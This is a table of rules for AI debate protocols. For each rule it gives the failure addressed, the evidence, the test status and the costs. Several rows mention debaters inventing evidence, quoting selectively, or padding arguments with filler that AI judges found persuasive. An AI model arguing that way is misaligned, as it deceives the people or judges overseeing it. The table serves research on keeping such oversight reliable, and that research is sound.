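| Critic writes before seeing the answers | The speaker words the objection first | Police use of outside challengers, with subtle effects | Untested | An extra critic and a second turn |
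| Simultaneous turns | The first speaker frames the question | Debates with this rule improved accuracy, but nobody isolated its effect | Only as part of debate | At least one further round |
| Cross-examination | Vague or shifting answers | Theory and informal trials by Barnes and colleagues | Tried, but without accuracy figures | Saved copies and many hidden questions |
| Checked quotations | Invented evidence | Judges did better with quotations from a story than without them | Yes | Needs a source, and debaters can quote selectively |
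| Length limits | Long lists and filler | AI judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiments found filler persuasive | Untested for accuracy | Less room to explain subtle flaws |
| Separate votes | Individual judges' random errors | 62.5% right by majority, 65.3% with confidence weighting | Yes, by reanalysis | Three or more judges |
| Discussion after a debate | Judges miss points that others notice | No gain among people; a gain in varied AI panels | Yes | Time, and higher confidence without higher accuracy |
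| Considering the opposite | The judge settles on an answer too early | Less bias in several experiments, but no gain in accuracy for Lenz and colleagues | Yes, but not on AI arguments | A few minutes, and perhaps too much caution |
| Listing objections before reading | The speaker's list directs the judge's attention | Only studies of objections that people list later | Untested | A few minutes, and some knowledge of the subject |
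| Checklist with separate scores | Many good answers hide a missing one | General research on breaking decisions into parts | Untested | Someone has to write and update the list |
| Warnings | The judge doesn't notice the technique | A review found warnings about bias insufficient | Yes, but not on AI arguments | Almost none, but judges may distrust sound answers |
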